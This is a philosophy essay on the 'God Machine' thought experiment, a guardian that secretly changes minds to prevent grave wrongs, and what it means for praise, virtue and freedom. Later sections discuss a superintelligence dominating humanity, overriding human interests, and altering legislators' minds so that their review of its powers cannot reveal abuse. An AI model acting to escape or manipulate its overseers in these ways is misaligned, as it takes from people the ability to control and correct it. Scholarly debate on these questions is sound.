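The God Machine changes people's minds without their knowledge. Anton, whom it stopped, would believe that he had overcome a terrible temptation himself. His neighbour Clara, who really did overcome one, would remember her decision in much the same way. Even someone who remembers no temptation cannot be sure that she never had one, since the machine can make people forget.

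In *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, Young argues that people in this world seem unable to give warranted praise to others, or to themselves, for refraining from gross wrongs. This is partly because he thinks people deserve such praise only if they are aware that they could have done otherwise. A separate problem is that the interventions are secret, so people cannot tell who was stopped. If two students hand in identical perfect exams and one of them copied, an examiner who cannot find out which may have no good reason to praise either, but the honest student still deserves her mark. Clara is like the honest student, except that she cannot tell whether she refrained on her own or was stopped.

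An earlier article by Young (2017) supports separating these two problems. Young argues that being able to do otherwise is sufficient for responsibility but not necessary. If a person could have acted differently, we don't have to wonder whether she would have, so we don't need to give her the benefit of the doubt. For cases where she had no alternative, Young proposes the Twin World Condition, which compares what she did with what she would have done in a world that differs only in giving her a morally different option. If the two match, she is responsible in both worlds.

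In Young's example, a driver can steer down any of three roads, each with a pedestrian in the way. She is to blame for hitting someone if she would have done so even with a fourth, empty road available, but not if she would have taken that road. By the same test, Clara is responsible for sparing her intended victim if she would also have spared him without a guardian, even if nobody knows that she would have.

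The test works less well for people whom the guardian stops by mistake. Such a person refrains in the actual world because the guardian makes her, but she would also have refrained in the twin world. If we compare only the outcomes, the two worlds match, so the test counts her as responsible for a refusal that the guardian produced. Young designed the test for worlds where an intervention is possible, and could reply that a forced refusal is not the person's own action. We would then need to know what caused the refusal as well as what she would have done in the twin world.

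### A thousand tempted people

How much a silent guardian would hide depends on how many people would have refrained anyway. Suppose that 1,000 people are tempted to commit a grave wrong, and that 990 of them would refrain if left alone. The guardian stops 99% of the ten who would not. It also makes mistakes, and stops 1% of the 990. On average, the results are:

| | Guardian stops them | Guardian leaves them alone |
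|---|---|---|
| Would have refrained (990) | 9.9 | 980.1 |
| Would have done wrong (10) | 9.9 | 0.1 |

Half of the guardian's 19.8 interventions are mistakes, even though it is right about 99% of each group, because the group that would have refrained is 99 times as large as the group that would have done wrong. For 95% of interventions to be correct, it could wrongly stop only one in 1,900 of the people who would have refrained, instead of one in 100.

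Only the 0.1 whom the guardian misses do anything wrong, so 999.9 people refrain. Of these, 980.1 did so unaided, which is about 98.0%.

Bayes's rule tells us how much we learn about someone's character by seeing her refrain. Before we see what she does, the probability that she is one of the 990 is 0.99. If she is, she certainly refrains, with or without the guardian's help. If she is one of the other ten, she still refrains with probability 0.99, because the guardian nearly always stops her. So once we have seen her refrain, the probability that she would have done so unaided is

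(0.99 × 1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.99 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.9901.

It has risen from 99% to 99.01%. Without a guardian, it would have risen to 100%, because the other ten would all have done wrong.

These numbers both support and weaken Young's objection. Seeing Clara refrain gives us almost no new evidence about her character. But if we praise everyone who refrains, we will be right about 98% of them, and people often praise each other on weaker grounds. Our confidence comes almost entirely from knowing that most people in the group are decent. If only 500 of the 1,000 would have refrained on their own, and the guardian were just as accurate, 995 people would refrain but only 495 of them unaided, so we would be right to praise only about half of them.

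The calculation also assumes there is a fact about what each person would have done. If nothing determines whether someone gives in to temptation, as many libertarians about free will believe, then 990 is only the number we should expect to refrain. For some of the people who were stopped, there may be no fact about whether the guardian made a mistake.

### Silence, private notice and a public record

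A guardian could remove much of this uncertainty by telling people what it had done. If it notified everyone it stopped, Clara would know from the lack of a notice that she had refused by herself, but other people would have only her word for it. If it published a complete and trustworthy record of everyone it stopped, other people could check that she and others had refrained unaided, and praise them with confidence. Young's objection, as far as it concerns knowledge, therefore applies to guardians that keep their interventions secret.

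This knowledge would harm the people who were stopped. Tal and Tierney quote Susan Wolf's observation that undeserved blame does someone an injustice, whereas undeserved praise tends to be a harmless mistake. With the numbers above, a silent guardian would lead people to give undeserved praise to 19.8 of the original thousand. A public record would remove that praise, but it would also bring suspicion of planning a grave wrong on 9.9 people who would have refrained.

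But undeserved praise can be harmful. If the guardian stays silent, Anton's brother will go on having dinner with him. The brother is safe from poison, but he might also lend Anton his savings or let him manage their mother's affairs, and the guardian will not step in if Anton cheats him or treats her unkindly. Neither brother knows what happened, so Anton cannot apologise and his brother cannot forgive him, and their relationship may survive only because they don't know.

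A private notice would let Anton decide how to respond. Under a guardian over acts, he could apologise for having decided on murder. Under a guardian over decisions, he would learn only that the guardian had expected him to decide on it, and half of such expectations are wrong. He could compare the notice with his memories. He would have good reason to believe it if he had been choosing a day for the murder, and good reason to disbelieve it if he had been about to phone his brother and make up. Someone with less clear memories might spend years wrongly thinking that she had nearly killed a person.

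In a passage that Persson and Savulescu quote from his book *How to be Good*, Harris complained that the God Machine would have prevented anyone from learning from moral mistakes. They replied that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, and that whatever they might learn from atrocities does not justify the harm to the victims. A notice would give Anton a chance to learn how close he had come without his brother dying, whereas if he were told nothing, he would learn only that he could trust himself.

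With a public record, Anton's brother would learn about the intervention even if Anton didn't want to tell him. He could then ask for an apology, forgive Anton or stay away from him. But if the entry meant only that the guardian had predicted a decision, he would have to assume an even chance that the prediction was right. By contrast, someone the guardian had stopped twice would have a 99% chance of being a person who would give in, if such people would do so every time and the guardian's mistakes were independent of each other. The mistakes might well not be independent, though, because the guardian could mistake a woman's anger for murderous intent every time she lost her temper.

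Persson and Savulescu defend the God Machine's access to people's thoughts by comparing it with God's. They point out that believers accept that God knows their thoughts and never complain that this violates their privacy. The comparison gives less support to a public record, since believers do not usually expect God to reveal their thoughts to other people.

A guardian over outcomes would least need to publish its predictions. It could wait until Anton had poured the poison, then record what he did and when. It would hardly ever list someone for a temptation she would have resisted, because she would have done nothing to record. Anton could still say that he had mistaken the bottle for sugar, but his brother could look at the bottle to check whether that was plausible.

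## Can people be virtuous if grave wrongdoing is impossible?

Anton may be a cruel man even if a guardian never lets him hurt his brother. Cruelty is a settled disposition that someone can have for years without a chance to act on it. Virtues are dispositions too, and they involve more than behaviour. An honest woman notices when something she said has misled a friend, feels uncomfortable about it, and puts it right. She does so whatever her mood and whether or not the friend would find out.

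If a guardian made grave wrongs impossible, an honest person would have fewer ways to go wrong, but she would still notice, feel and do the things that make her honest. There seems to be no reason she would stop being honest. It is less clear how we should judge people whose vices the guardian keeps from showing, or how anyone born under a guardian would acquire a good character.

### A fragile glass in its packing

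Many philosophers think that a fragile glass stays fragile even when packed so well that it cannot break. This is a problem for the simplest account of dispositions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), which says that an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if and only if it would do it in those conditions. The packed glass would not break if struck, so on this account it isn't fragile. The usual explanation is that the packing masks the fragility. It leaves the glass unchanged but blocks the process by which a blow would normally break it.

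A guardian over acts would mask cruelty in the same way. If Anton decides to poison his brother and the guardian stops his hand from tipping the bottle, he is still as cruel as before. *On Dispositional Masks* adds that a glass's wrapping masks its fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass. A guardian could therefore mask the cruelty of a man who never gets angry enough to attack anyone, even though it never has to stop him. Even if Fischer is right that the actual sequence of events settles whether someone deserves credit for an act, that sequence may not reveal everything about their character.

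The God Machine works differently, because it changes people's minds. The encyclopedia describes a device that makes a live electrical wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is live until then, even though it would never conduct electricity if something touched it. Similarly, a man may hate his brother for years, because the God Machine removes his murderous feelings only when he is about to act on them. He is a hateful man for all those years, and whether he is one afterwards depends on how long the change lasts.

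A guardian can also make people appear to have virtues they lack. David Lewis imagined someone who hates styrofoam so much that he tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. Such a dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. A corrupt building inspector under a guardian over decisions is like this dish. If a developer offered him a bribe to approve dangerous wiring, he would refuse it, but only because the guardian would make him. On the simplest account of dispositions, he would count as disposed to refuse such bribes, and so would everyone else.

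On Lewis's own account, roughly, an object has a disposition if something in its own nature would combine with the triggering conditions to cause the response. This alone doesn't stop the corrupt inspector from counting as honest, because his greed and the developer's offer would together trigger the guardian, which would cause him to refuse. Lewis dealt with the dish by requiring that a fragile object break by a direct and standard process. We can add a similar requirement for honesty. An honest person refuses because she sees what is wrong with accepting, but the inspector's refusal would depend on the guardian's response to his greed.

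Some philosophers deny that the packed glass is still disposed to break when struck. Choi and Gundersen say it is disposed only to break when struck without its packing. On their view, Anton would no longer be disposed to kill, only to kill when there is no guardian. If the guardian failed overnight, he would become disposed to kill in his sleep, though nothing about him had changed. This seems an odd way to describe someone's character, but the disagreement matters little here, because even on their view Anton is disposed to kill when there is no guardian, and that disposition is what worries us about him.

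An inspector can still show her honesty by refusing a bribe of her own accord, since a guardian has no reason to block her refusal. But some virtues would lack occasions to be exercised. A woman who would have stood between a gunman and his victim may never meet a gunman. She is still courageous, just as a glass that nobody has struck is still fragile, but she and everyone else may never find out.

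### Not wanting the money, and wanting it

Aristotle distinguished virtue from self-control. A temperate man and a self-controlled man may both stop after two glasses of wine. The temperate man doesn't want a third, whereas the self-controlled man does but resists. Aristotle thought the temperate man had the better character, because his desires agree with his judgement. Many people today would give more credit to the man who had to struggle.

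Ruth and Owen, the inspectors who each turned down £50,000, illustrate the difference. Suppose the money has no appeal for Ruth once she has thought about the families in the flats. Owen also refuses for the families' sake, but he wants the money nearly as much as he wants to protect them.

A guardian hardly threatens Ruth's credit. We admire her because the families matter so much to her that the bribe doesn't tempt her, whether or not she could have accepted it. We admire Owen partly because he held out when he might have given in. Under a guardian over decisions, he could not have given in, so the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) is more plausible as an objection to praising him than to praising her. Frankfurt would answer that Owen's effort was his own and was enough by itself. That seems right if the guardian left him to struggle. But a guardian that acts on strong temptation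 would have stepped in before he could win, and if he knew he could not take the bribe, he might have felt no need to struggle. So Owen, unlike Ruth, keeps his credit only in some of these cases.

Self-control also comes in degrees. Pawl and Timpe (2009), in *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven*, compare a newly sober drunkard with someone who has been sober for twenty years. Both drink exactly as much as they should, but the second can resist temptations that would lead the first back to drink. Pawl and Timpe suggest that there may be no limit to how firmly a person can hold to a virtue. The newly sober man would probably become more like the other by resisting many drinks that he wanted.

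Aristotle thought people acquire virtues largely through this kind of practice, becoming just by doing just acts. Ruth may once have been as torn as Owen is. So if a guardian leaves virtuous people as they are but ends other people's struggles, the next generation might have fewer virtuous people.

### "I can do no other"

Being unable to do wrong sometimes seems to add to a person's merit. A well-known example is Martin Luther, who refused to recant and said he could do no other. *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014), an article about the God Machine, quotes a version of his speech in which he adds that acting against conscience is "neither safe for us, nor open to us".

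In *Free Will*, Kane discusses Daniel Dennett's argument that even if Luther was literally right that he could not have recanted, given his character and motives, he was taking full responsibility for what he did, not making an excuse. Frankfurt later used the term "volitional necessity" for cases like this, in which someone cares about something so much that he cannot bring himself to act against it and would not want to be able to.

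Luther may have been exaggerating, but Pawl and Timpe say that neither of them could choose to torture an innocent child for a nickel. They see no good reason to do it, and they think they would be worse people if they could choose it. On their account, character affects both what a person counts as a reason and how much weight she gives it. Their example is Teresa, who could not bring herself to swindle a homeless shelter to pay for a luxurious holiday. If she were greedier, the holiday would seem more important to her and the poor less so.

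They use these examples to address an old theological problem. According to Christian tradition, people in heaven have free will but can no longer sin, and it isn't obvious how both can be true. Pawl and Timpe answer that these people freely formed their characters on earth until they could no longer see any reason to sin. They can still choose between good things, such as whether to sing in the choir or play the harp, or whether to pray for all their descendants or for one friend. Some of these choices matter morally, because one option may be better than another even if neither is wrong.

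God is a harder case, because a perfectly good God was never able to sin and did not become good by making choices. According to a review of Kevin Timpe's later book, *Free Will in Philosophical Theology*, Timpe holds that nothing outside God's nature determines what God does. This may explain why God is free, but it doesn't fully explain why God deserves praise. Reid complained that Cato's goodness was not Cato's own work, and the same complaint applies to God.

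### Smith's wife

These cases are not enough to show that people would keep their credit under a guardian, because Luther's inability came from his own conscience. Thomas Aquinas, in a passage that Pawl and Timpe quote, distinguishes two ways a good act can be necessary. Compulsion by someone else reduces the praise a person deserves, because it is contrary to her will. Necessity that comes from her own inclination to do good increases the praise, because she then wills the act more strongly.

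A guardian that forces an inspector to refuse a bribe compels him in Aquinas's sense. When it leaves Ruth alone, it neither compels her nor strengthens her concern for the families, so its presence is no reason to praise her less or more. If she could not have brought herself to take the money anyway, her inability is like Luther's, and she deserves whatever credit that brings. The guardian's readiness to stop her is then only a second reason why she could not have taken it.

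Pawl and Timpe give an example that closely fits a guardian. They use it to object to the idea that God might keep people in heaven from sinning by placing them only in situations where they would freely do right. In the example, Smith is prone to adultery, but his wife knows exactly which situations would lead him into it and keeps him out of them so well that he never commits adultery again. She does the same for theft and every other sin. Pawl and Timpe deny that this makes Smith morally perfect, just as keeping a coward away from the front line doesn't make him brave.

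They are surely right about Smith, and the same is true of a contract killer whom a guardian has kept harmless. But keeping a brave soldier away from the front line doesn't make her a coward either. A neighbour of Smith's who is faithful because he loves his wife is no less faithful if she has also kept him away from temptation. So an inability imposed from outside, such as an inspector's inability to take a bribe under a guardian, may reveal nothing about the person, whereas Luther's inability was part of what was admirable about him.

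### Choices that form a character

Kane thinks Luther's responsibility also depends on where his conscience came from. As a libertarian about free will, he holds that a person is ultimately responsible for an act only if she is responsible for anything that is a sufficient reason for it. If Luther's character and motives fully explain his refusal, he must be at least partly responsible for having them to be ultimately responsible for it. Kane compares this with Aristotle's claim that a man who is responsible for the wicked acts that result from his character must once have been responsible for forming it.

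This requirement could lead to an endless regress, since Luther would have formed his character through earlier acts, which came from an earlier character. Kane stops the regress with "self-forming actions", which are undetermined choices that a person makes when torn, and could have made either way willingly and for reasons. In his main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and get help out of conscience, but also to keep going out of ambition. Whichever she does, she makes one set of motives win, which helps to form the person she becomes.

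On this view, credit for an unavoidable act traces back to earlier choices that the person could have made differently. Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, therefore agrees with Frankfurt that PAP is false as a claim about every act, but argues that no Frankfurt case can include a self-forming action. Pereboom's Joe, who cheats on his taxes, either ignores his moral reasons or pays attention to them. If he ignores them, he has no real motive to be honest, so he isn't torn. If he pays attention to them, the device takes over. Either way, the choice doesn't form his character, though he may be responsible for making it. An inspector under a guardian over decisions would be in the same position. She might deserve credit for refusing the bribe, but refusing could not be one of the choices that made her honest.

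Kittle, in *Heavenly freedom, derivative freedom, and the value of free choices*, accepts this kind of tracing for responsibility but not for freedom. A drunk driver who falls asleep and hits a child is responsible because she chose to drink and drive, but she does nothing freely while asleep. Kittle concludes that people in heaven are responsible for not sinning because of their earlier choices, but do not freely refrain. He also describes Suzy, who has made herself so virtuous that she rushes to help a fallen old man without choosing to. If he is right, any credit Suzy deserves for helping would come from the choices that made her so kind, not from a free choice at that moment.

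Another critic, Benjamin Matheson, objects that choices which fix a person's character have little value. According to Kittle, Matheson thinks free choice is valuable only if people can change their minds later, and he compares a fixed character to a contract that makes someone a slave. Kittle replies that a one-year slave contract would let the person reconsider every year but would be nearly as bad as a permanent one, so slave contracts must be bad mostly for some other reason. This seems right. Teresa does not seem to have lost anything valuable when she became unable to swindle the homeless.

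### Someone born under a guardian

Suppose Ines was born long after a guardian over decisions began operating, and it has never had to intervene with her. At forty, she could not bring herself to kill anyone. The tracing account gives her credit for this only if she helped form the character behind it, and she has never faced a choice about killing in which she could have chosen wrongly.

If the guardian prevents assaults, Ines cannot have become kind in quite the way Kane's businesswoman might, by stopping to help someone being assaulted in an alley. But on the morning of an important meeting, she might find a man who has twisted his ankle and would like help getting home. Leaving him there would be unkind but not a grave wrong, so the guardian would let her walk past. She could be just as torn as the businesswoman, and her choice could shape her character in the same way.

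Kane's requirement probably still allows Ines credit if she has made such choices, even though the guardian is enough to ensure that she will not decide to kill and she isn't responsible for the guardian. Kane presumably counts as sufficient reasons only the things that actually explain what a person does, and Ines's restraint is explained by her concern for other people rather than by the guardian. If the guardian counted as a sufficient reason for her restraint, Kane could not allow, as he does, that Joe may be responsible for cheating.

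Ines also differs from people in dystopian novels. Kane's *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood* (2009) discusses *Brave New World* and *Walden Two*, in which experts condition people from birth to want only what they can have. These people can do whatever they want, but others have decided what they want. The guardian has closed off some of Ines's options without choosing her desires. If she had wanted to hurt people, it would have intervened only when she was about to decide to do it.

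Her brother Mateo has a weaker claim to credit. As a boy he had violent rages, and whenever he was about to do something terrible, the guardian replaced his anger with sympathy. The sympathy gradually became permanent, and he is now as gentle as she is. Pawl and Timpe say that God could give someone a perfect character directly, but that the person would then not be free. Mateo's gentleness came largely from the guardian, so a defender of tracing will give him less credit for it, though he may deserve some for how he has treated people since.

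It might make a difference if Mateo had wanted the change. Kittle reports James Sennett's suggestion that when people die before they are good enough for heaven, God completes their characters, and that they have implicitly agreed to this by trying to become better. If Mateo had hated his rages and worked hard to control them, the guardian would have finished something he had begun. But as a small child, he can hardly have agreed to that.

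### Learning from lesser wrongs

Ines's case depends on her having had enough choices of the right kind. Persson and Savulescu replied to Harris that people under the God Machine could still learn from lesser wrongs such as petty theft. Their reply also depends on people having enough choices of the right kind.

Persson and Savulescu support their other point, that no lesson could justify an atrocity, with Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. Ivan Karamazov tells his brother about a couple who systematically abused their little daughter. People have told him that without such things nobody could have known good and evil, and he asks why anyone should know them "when it costs so much". His question is a powerful reason to protect the girl, but it concerns whether the knowledge is worth her suffering. Harris could accept that it isn't and still maintain that people under the God Machine would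 be less virtuous. To answer him on that point, Persson and Savulescu need the claim about lesser wrongs.

That claim is plausible because most people already learn this way. A child hits her sister, sees her cry and feels ashamed. She learns to notice when she is hurting someone, to care about it, and to stop herself when she is angry. An adult who would never kill anyone probably draws on much the same habits. Hardly anyone learns that murder is wrong by committing one, or refrains from it because of a long inner struggle. The guardian would not prevent any of these childhood lessons.

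Lesser wrongs can also involve very strong temptations. A man may have to struggle far harder to stay sober, keep a painful promise or remain with a sick wife than to avoid killing anyone. Persson and Savulescu's God Machine allows drinking and infidelity, so he would face these struggles without its help. Kane's self-forming actions require a person to be torn. How torn she is depends on how much she wants each option, so she can be deeply torn even when the wrong choice would do little harm. If the machine intervenes only in atrocities, it leaves people most of the choices that test them.

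A guardian that prevented grave wrongdoing would still remove some experiences that lesser wrongs cannot replace. Someone who has told small lies all his life might discover, when he has an enemy at his mercy, that he cannot bring himself to kill him, and the discovery might make him a different man. He could never learn this under a guardian over decisions through a choice that might have gone the other way. He could under a guardian over acts, but only if he didn't already know that any attempt to kill would fail. Murderers also sometimes become good people through remorse, and a guardian would prevent the crimes they learned from. Few people become good in either of these ways, and the murderers' reform comes only after their victims have died, but the loss would be real for those few.

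How much room for virtue remains also depends on how serious a wrong must be before the machine prevents it. If Persson and Savulescu's elected assembly kept adding minor wrongs to the machine's list as they became common, the list might eventually include lying and everyday unkindness, and children would grow up with only good options. They could still choose between better and worse ones, as people in heaven do on Pawl and Timpe's account. But in their account, those people formed their characters on earth, where they could do wrong. A child who had never been able to lie might become generous by giving away more than she had to, but her honesty would be much harder to trace to any choice of her own.

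## Does a guardian that never acts still make people less free?

Even if Frankfurt is right that an intervener that never acts takes nothing away from a person's credit, it might still take away some of that person's freedom. Suppose a slave has an easy-going owner who lets him come and go as he likes, and he sits up all night with a sick neighbour because he is fond of her. He is still a slave, even though he deserves as much credit for his kindness as a free man would.

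The answer depends on what freedom is. Suppose a building inspector turns down a bribe, and a guardian would have stopped her if she had tried to take it. She has lost no freedom if being free only means that nobody interferes with her. But if freedom depends on how many options she has, she has lost one, because she could not have taken the bribe. The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks her freedom also depends on whether anyone has the power to interfere with her at will.

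### The kind master

Pettit defends a tradition called republicanism, which is unrelated to the American party. On his view, a person is free only if nobody dominates her. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes his definition: one agent dominates another to the extent that he has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make.

Power is arbitrary, in the sense used here, if the people subject to it have no reliable way to control its use, such as rules and procedures that its holder must follow. It need not be random or malicious. A judge who can jail you only after a fair trial has power over you, but not arbitrary power. A slave-owner has arbitrary power over his slave even if he would use it only for the slave's good.

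Unused power counts because the definition requires only a capacity to interfere. Pettit compares this position to a horse's when its rider lets it go where it pleases but still holds the reins and can redirect it whenever he likes. The slave can likewise visit his neighbour tonight only because his owner doesn't mind, so he has good reason to watch his owner's moods and laugh at his jokes. Pettit's "eyeball test" for domination is whether people can look each other in the eye without this kind of deference.

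Pettit would presumably say that Black dominates Jones, whereas Frankfurt tells us to ignore Black. They don't contradict each other, because Frankfurt asks why Jones did what he did, and Black isn't part of the explanation. Pettit asks how secure a person's choices are, which depends on what other people could do to her.

### Is the God Machine a master?

In 2012 Savulescu and Persson argued that the God Machine would take away people's freedom to fall, but would not infringe the freedom of anyone who chose to act morally. Sparrow replied that freedom is partly a relation between persons, so we cannot judge it just by looking at one person's alternatives. He applied Pettit's example of a kind slave-owner to the machine. His argument runs roughly like this:

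1. Someone who could interfere at will in all of another person's choices dominates that person, even if he never interferes.
2. The God Machine could use the techniques that prevent murder to control people's motives more generally.
3. So the God Machine dominates everyone, including people whose minds it never alters.
4. Nobody who lives under domination is free.
5. So the God Machine makes everyone unfree.

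Sparrow concludes that the machine removes people's freedom "altogether".

The most disputable claim is that the machine could interfere at will. It has the means to change anyone's taste in music, but if its programming rules this out, nobody's tastes depend on its goodwill. A landslide that blocks the only road out of a village leaves the villagers with fewer options, but it does not dominate them, because they don't need anyone's permission. A guardian with rigid programming might be more like the landslide than the slave-owner. We would then have to ask who could reprogram it. Much of Sparrow's article is about this kind of power, which the "enhancers" would have over the "enhanced", and he warns that authoritarian governments could use such technology to make people docile.

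But Savulescu and Persson's machine does not seem rigid. It teaches itself, and when people in the story disagree about whether it should prevent adultery, the machine settles the question. Harris argues that any such machine would have to think for itself, so we could not rely on it to follow its makers' programme. It might persuade itself that the pleasures of sight and sex lead people into temptation, and then engineer all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. This is far-fetched as a prediction, but the machine dominates people if it could decide to do this and nobody could stop it, however unlikely it is to do so.

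Even so, "altogether" seems too strong. Luck quotes Pettit's own view that non-domination comes in degrees of intensity and extent. A guardian that could only jam weapons would dominate people much less than one with access to their brains.

### Three passports

In Harris's examples, people lose something without noticing, because a passport is secretly cancelled or hoarded painkillers are swapped for sugar pills. To show why the painkillers matter even to someone who never takes them, Harris quotes Shakespeare's Cassius, who says he can shake off tyranny whenever he likes because he can always kill himself. Someone whose pills had been secretly swapped might mistakenly feel as free as Cassius.

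The examples are persuasive, but in both someone has already interfered, so they are about lost options more than unused power. Suppose Mina, Joel and Petra all stay at home for the rest of their lives. An official has secretly cancelled Mina's passport, so she cannot travel. Joel's is valid, but an official could cancel it on a whim and he would have no appeal, so he can travel only as long as the official lets him. Petra's is also valid, and only a court could cancel it, after a public hearing and for reasons set out in law. She might lose it one day, but she does not depend on anyone's whim.

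A guardian puts everyone in Mina's position with regard to murder, because they have already lost that option. For other actions, they could be in Joel's position or Petra's, depending on who controls the guardian and how. Harris's examples show that losing an option is a loss even when people don't notice it, but they don't settle whether losing one terrible option is serious, or whether the guardian also threatens the options that remain.

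### Laws that nobody can break

Harris compared life under the God Machine to selling or giving yourself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu call this an exaggeration and compare it instead to a social contract that imposes laws on everyone who enters it. Laws restrict our freedom, but in decent states they leave us so much of it that nobody could properly call us slaves. They admit that the machine, unlike a law, removes the ability to commit grave wrongs as well as the freedom to do so, but they think the horror of those wrongs justifies this.

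A kind slave-owner may restrict his slave even less than the machine restricts people, so pointing out how little the machine restricts does not fully answer Harris. Republicans think the law of a good state avoids domination because citizens control it, not because it leaves them free to do a lot. Persson and Savulescu would have to show that people could control the machine in a similar way before using the comparison with law against Sparrow.

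The difference between removing permission and removing ability matters most when the rules are wrong. In Huckleberry Finn's Missouri, helping Jim escape counted as stealing, but Huck was still able to do it. If a guardian had shared the moral opinions of respectable people in Missouri, it would have changed Huck's mind on the raft, and he would have turned Jim in and felt proud of it.

Persson and Savulescu could answer that their machine prevents only acts like murder, torture and rape, about which there is no serious disagreement. That is a fair defence of their list, but respectable people in slaveholding Missouri also thought there was no serious disagreement about stealing, and they counted helping a slave escape as stealing.

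### A friendly superintelligence and God

In 2023 Sparrow extended his argument to any superintelligence, including one that was friendly to us and that nobody had built to prevent crime. He was responding to a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if we are lucky, such machines might decide to keep us as pets. Slightly simplified, Luck's reconstruction of Sparrow's argument is:

1. We should want to be free.
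2. If so, we should want to live under nobody's domination.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us.
4. So we should want no such superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence that asked us what we wanted before it acted would dominate us. A government has to listen to its citizens, but the final check on it is their power to overthrow it, and we could not overthrow a superintelligence.

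Perhaps engineers could build the guardian so that it was unable to want to harm us. Sparrow suspects that something with such limits might not be an agent, and so not genuinely intelligent. Luck is right to find this unconvincing. Most people could not form a desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less than agents. Sparrow also doubts whether anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and that doubt is harder to dismiss.

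Luck accepts for the sake of argument that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but points out that God would too. God could interfere in any of our choices, we could not overthrow him, and we could hardly look him in the eye as equals. His goodness would not change this, because on Pettit's account a benevolent power is still arbitrary if we have no control over it. If Sparrow's argument works, a parallel argument shows that we should not want God to exist. Anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe he does, therefore has to reject one of the premises.

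Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be free, or at least as free as possible. He imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their comfort. They will destroy or dominate all sentient life unless their superintelligence can act against their interests and stop them. Luck thinks we should prefer a superintelligence that would stop them, even though it dominates humanity. In his view, we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have while leaving a properly motivated power able to step in when that is right.

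Luck also draws on Anca Gheaus's argument that parents inevitably dominate their children to some extent, because preventing this would deprive children of more important things, such as intimacy and adequate care. He acknowledges that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Another difference is that parents' power over their children ends when the children grow up, while a permanent guardian's power over people would not end.

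Luck and Sparrow may disagree less than this suggests, because "we should want to be free" could mean two things. If it means that freedom is one important good among others, it is surely true. But then the argument shows only that domination is a reason against building a superintelligence, and there could be stronger reasons in favour. If it means that nothing could be worth a loss of freedom, the conclusion follows, but Luck's example makes the premise hard to believe. Sparrow conceded in his article on the God Machine that we cannot rule out that the machine's benefits would justify it, and Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of power to dominate us. Both think domination is bad to some extent, and they disagree mainly about how much weight to give it.

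Persson and Savulescu also compare the machine with God, but to defend it. Billions of people are comfortable with a God who could block any decision to commit an atrocity and never does. Persson and Savulescu can't see why the same people should object to a machine that has this power and uses it. Someone might reply that a perfectly good God would never abuse his power, while a machine might malfunction. They answer that a God who lets people torture children is not obviously perfectly good, so the machine might turn out to be more reliable. This is a reasonable reply about trust, but it doesn't answer Sparrow's objection, because trusting an owner completely doesn't make a slave free.

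### The people who would have been victims

The discussion so far has considered only the freedom of people who live under a guardian's power. But Luck's aliens would keep their freedom because a superintelligence took away some of humans' freedom, and something similar would happen on Earth.

A husband who has told his wife that he will kill her if she leaves dominates her in Pettit's sense, even if he does not touch her for months. She plans her days around his temper and would never dare to pack a suitcase. A guardian that prevented murder would take away his power to carry out the threat, so she could leave. She would then be freer to choose where she lives, whom she sees and whether she works. Preventing grave wrongs can therefore increase political freedom as well as reduce it.

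How much freedom she gained would depend on the guardian's design. If it kept its existence secret, she would be safe to leave but would have no reason to think so. If it controlled only outcomes, her husband could still attack her, and she would survive but might be too frightened to leave. Because the guardian would allow lesser wrongs, he could also go on insulting her and keeping her short of money.

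Pettit distinguishes domination by private individuals from domination by the state. A guardian would end much of the private kind, but it would have far more power over the woman than her husband ever had. She would probably welcome the exchange, as most people welcome having a police force, but republicans accept a police force only if citizens control it.

### Consent, public rules and review

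Asking people to agree to a guardian might make its power more legitimate, but it would not keep them free. Sparrow accepts that people may bind themselves, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. At worst, Sparrow thinks, this is the tyranny of an earlier self over a later one, and within limits we have a right to it. But Ulysses chose to be tied up, and his crew untied him once the ship had passed. A permanent guardian would also bind people who had voted against it and everyone born afterwards. Even someone who agreed to it would have no control over what it did next, and would be unfree in the same way as a man who sells himself into slavery.

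Public rules would help more. If people knew exactly which acts the guardian prevented, they could plan their lives without worrying about its whims. But rules reduce domination only if something makes the guardian follow them. If it follows them only because it wants to, people still depend on its goodwill, though they may be very lucky to have it.

Persson and Savulescu propose an elected assembly to review the God Machine. This is the most promising remedy, since it would give people some control over the machine. But the machine would interfere if members were about to change either of its permanent lists, for example by allowing torture. Persson and Savulescu defend this on the grounds that democracy is fallible, citing Hitler's rise in 1933.

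Democracies already put some questions beyond a vote. Germany's constitution, for instance, does not allow parliament to abolish the protection of human dignity, even by amendment. If parliament tried, the constitutional court could publicly strike down the amendment and explain why, and everyone would know what parliament had wanted. If a majority were about to legalise torture, the God Machine would change the members' minds before they voted. Nobody would know what the majority had intended, and the members themselves might believe they had never considered it.

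A permanent ban on legalising torture need not involve much domination. If nobody, including the machine, could alter the ban, it would restrict people as a landslide blocking a road does, without putting them under anyone's power, and few people would want the option it removed. But a machine able to change legislators' minds about torture could also change their minds about the machine, and their review of its powers could not then reveal the abuse. Suppose the assembly votes by 100 to 0 to renew the machine's powers. The vote would not help us tell whether the members sincerely approved of the machine or it had altered all their minds, because we would expect the same result in both cases.

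A guardian that could act only on weapons, vehicles and medicines, and not on people's brains, would not interfere with the assembly's judgement. The assembly could review each intervention afterwards and switch the guardian off if it chose. People would then have real control over the guardian, but they would lose the guarantee, since murder would be impossible only for as long as the assembly wanted it to be. In general, the more control people have over a guardian, the less reliably it can protect them from themselves. Persson and Savulescu choose the guarantee for the worst acts, but someone more concerned with avoiding domination would choose the off switch.

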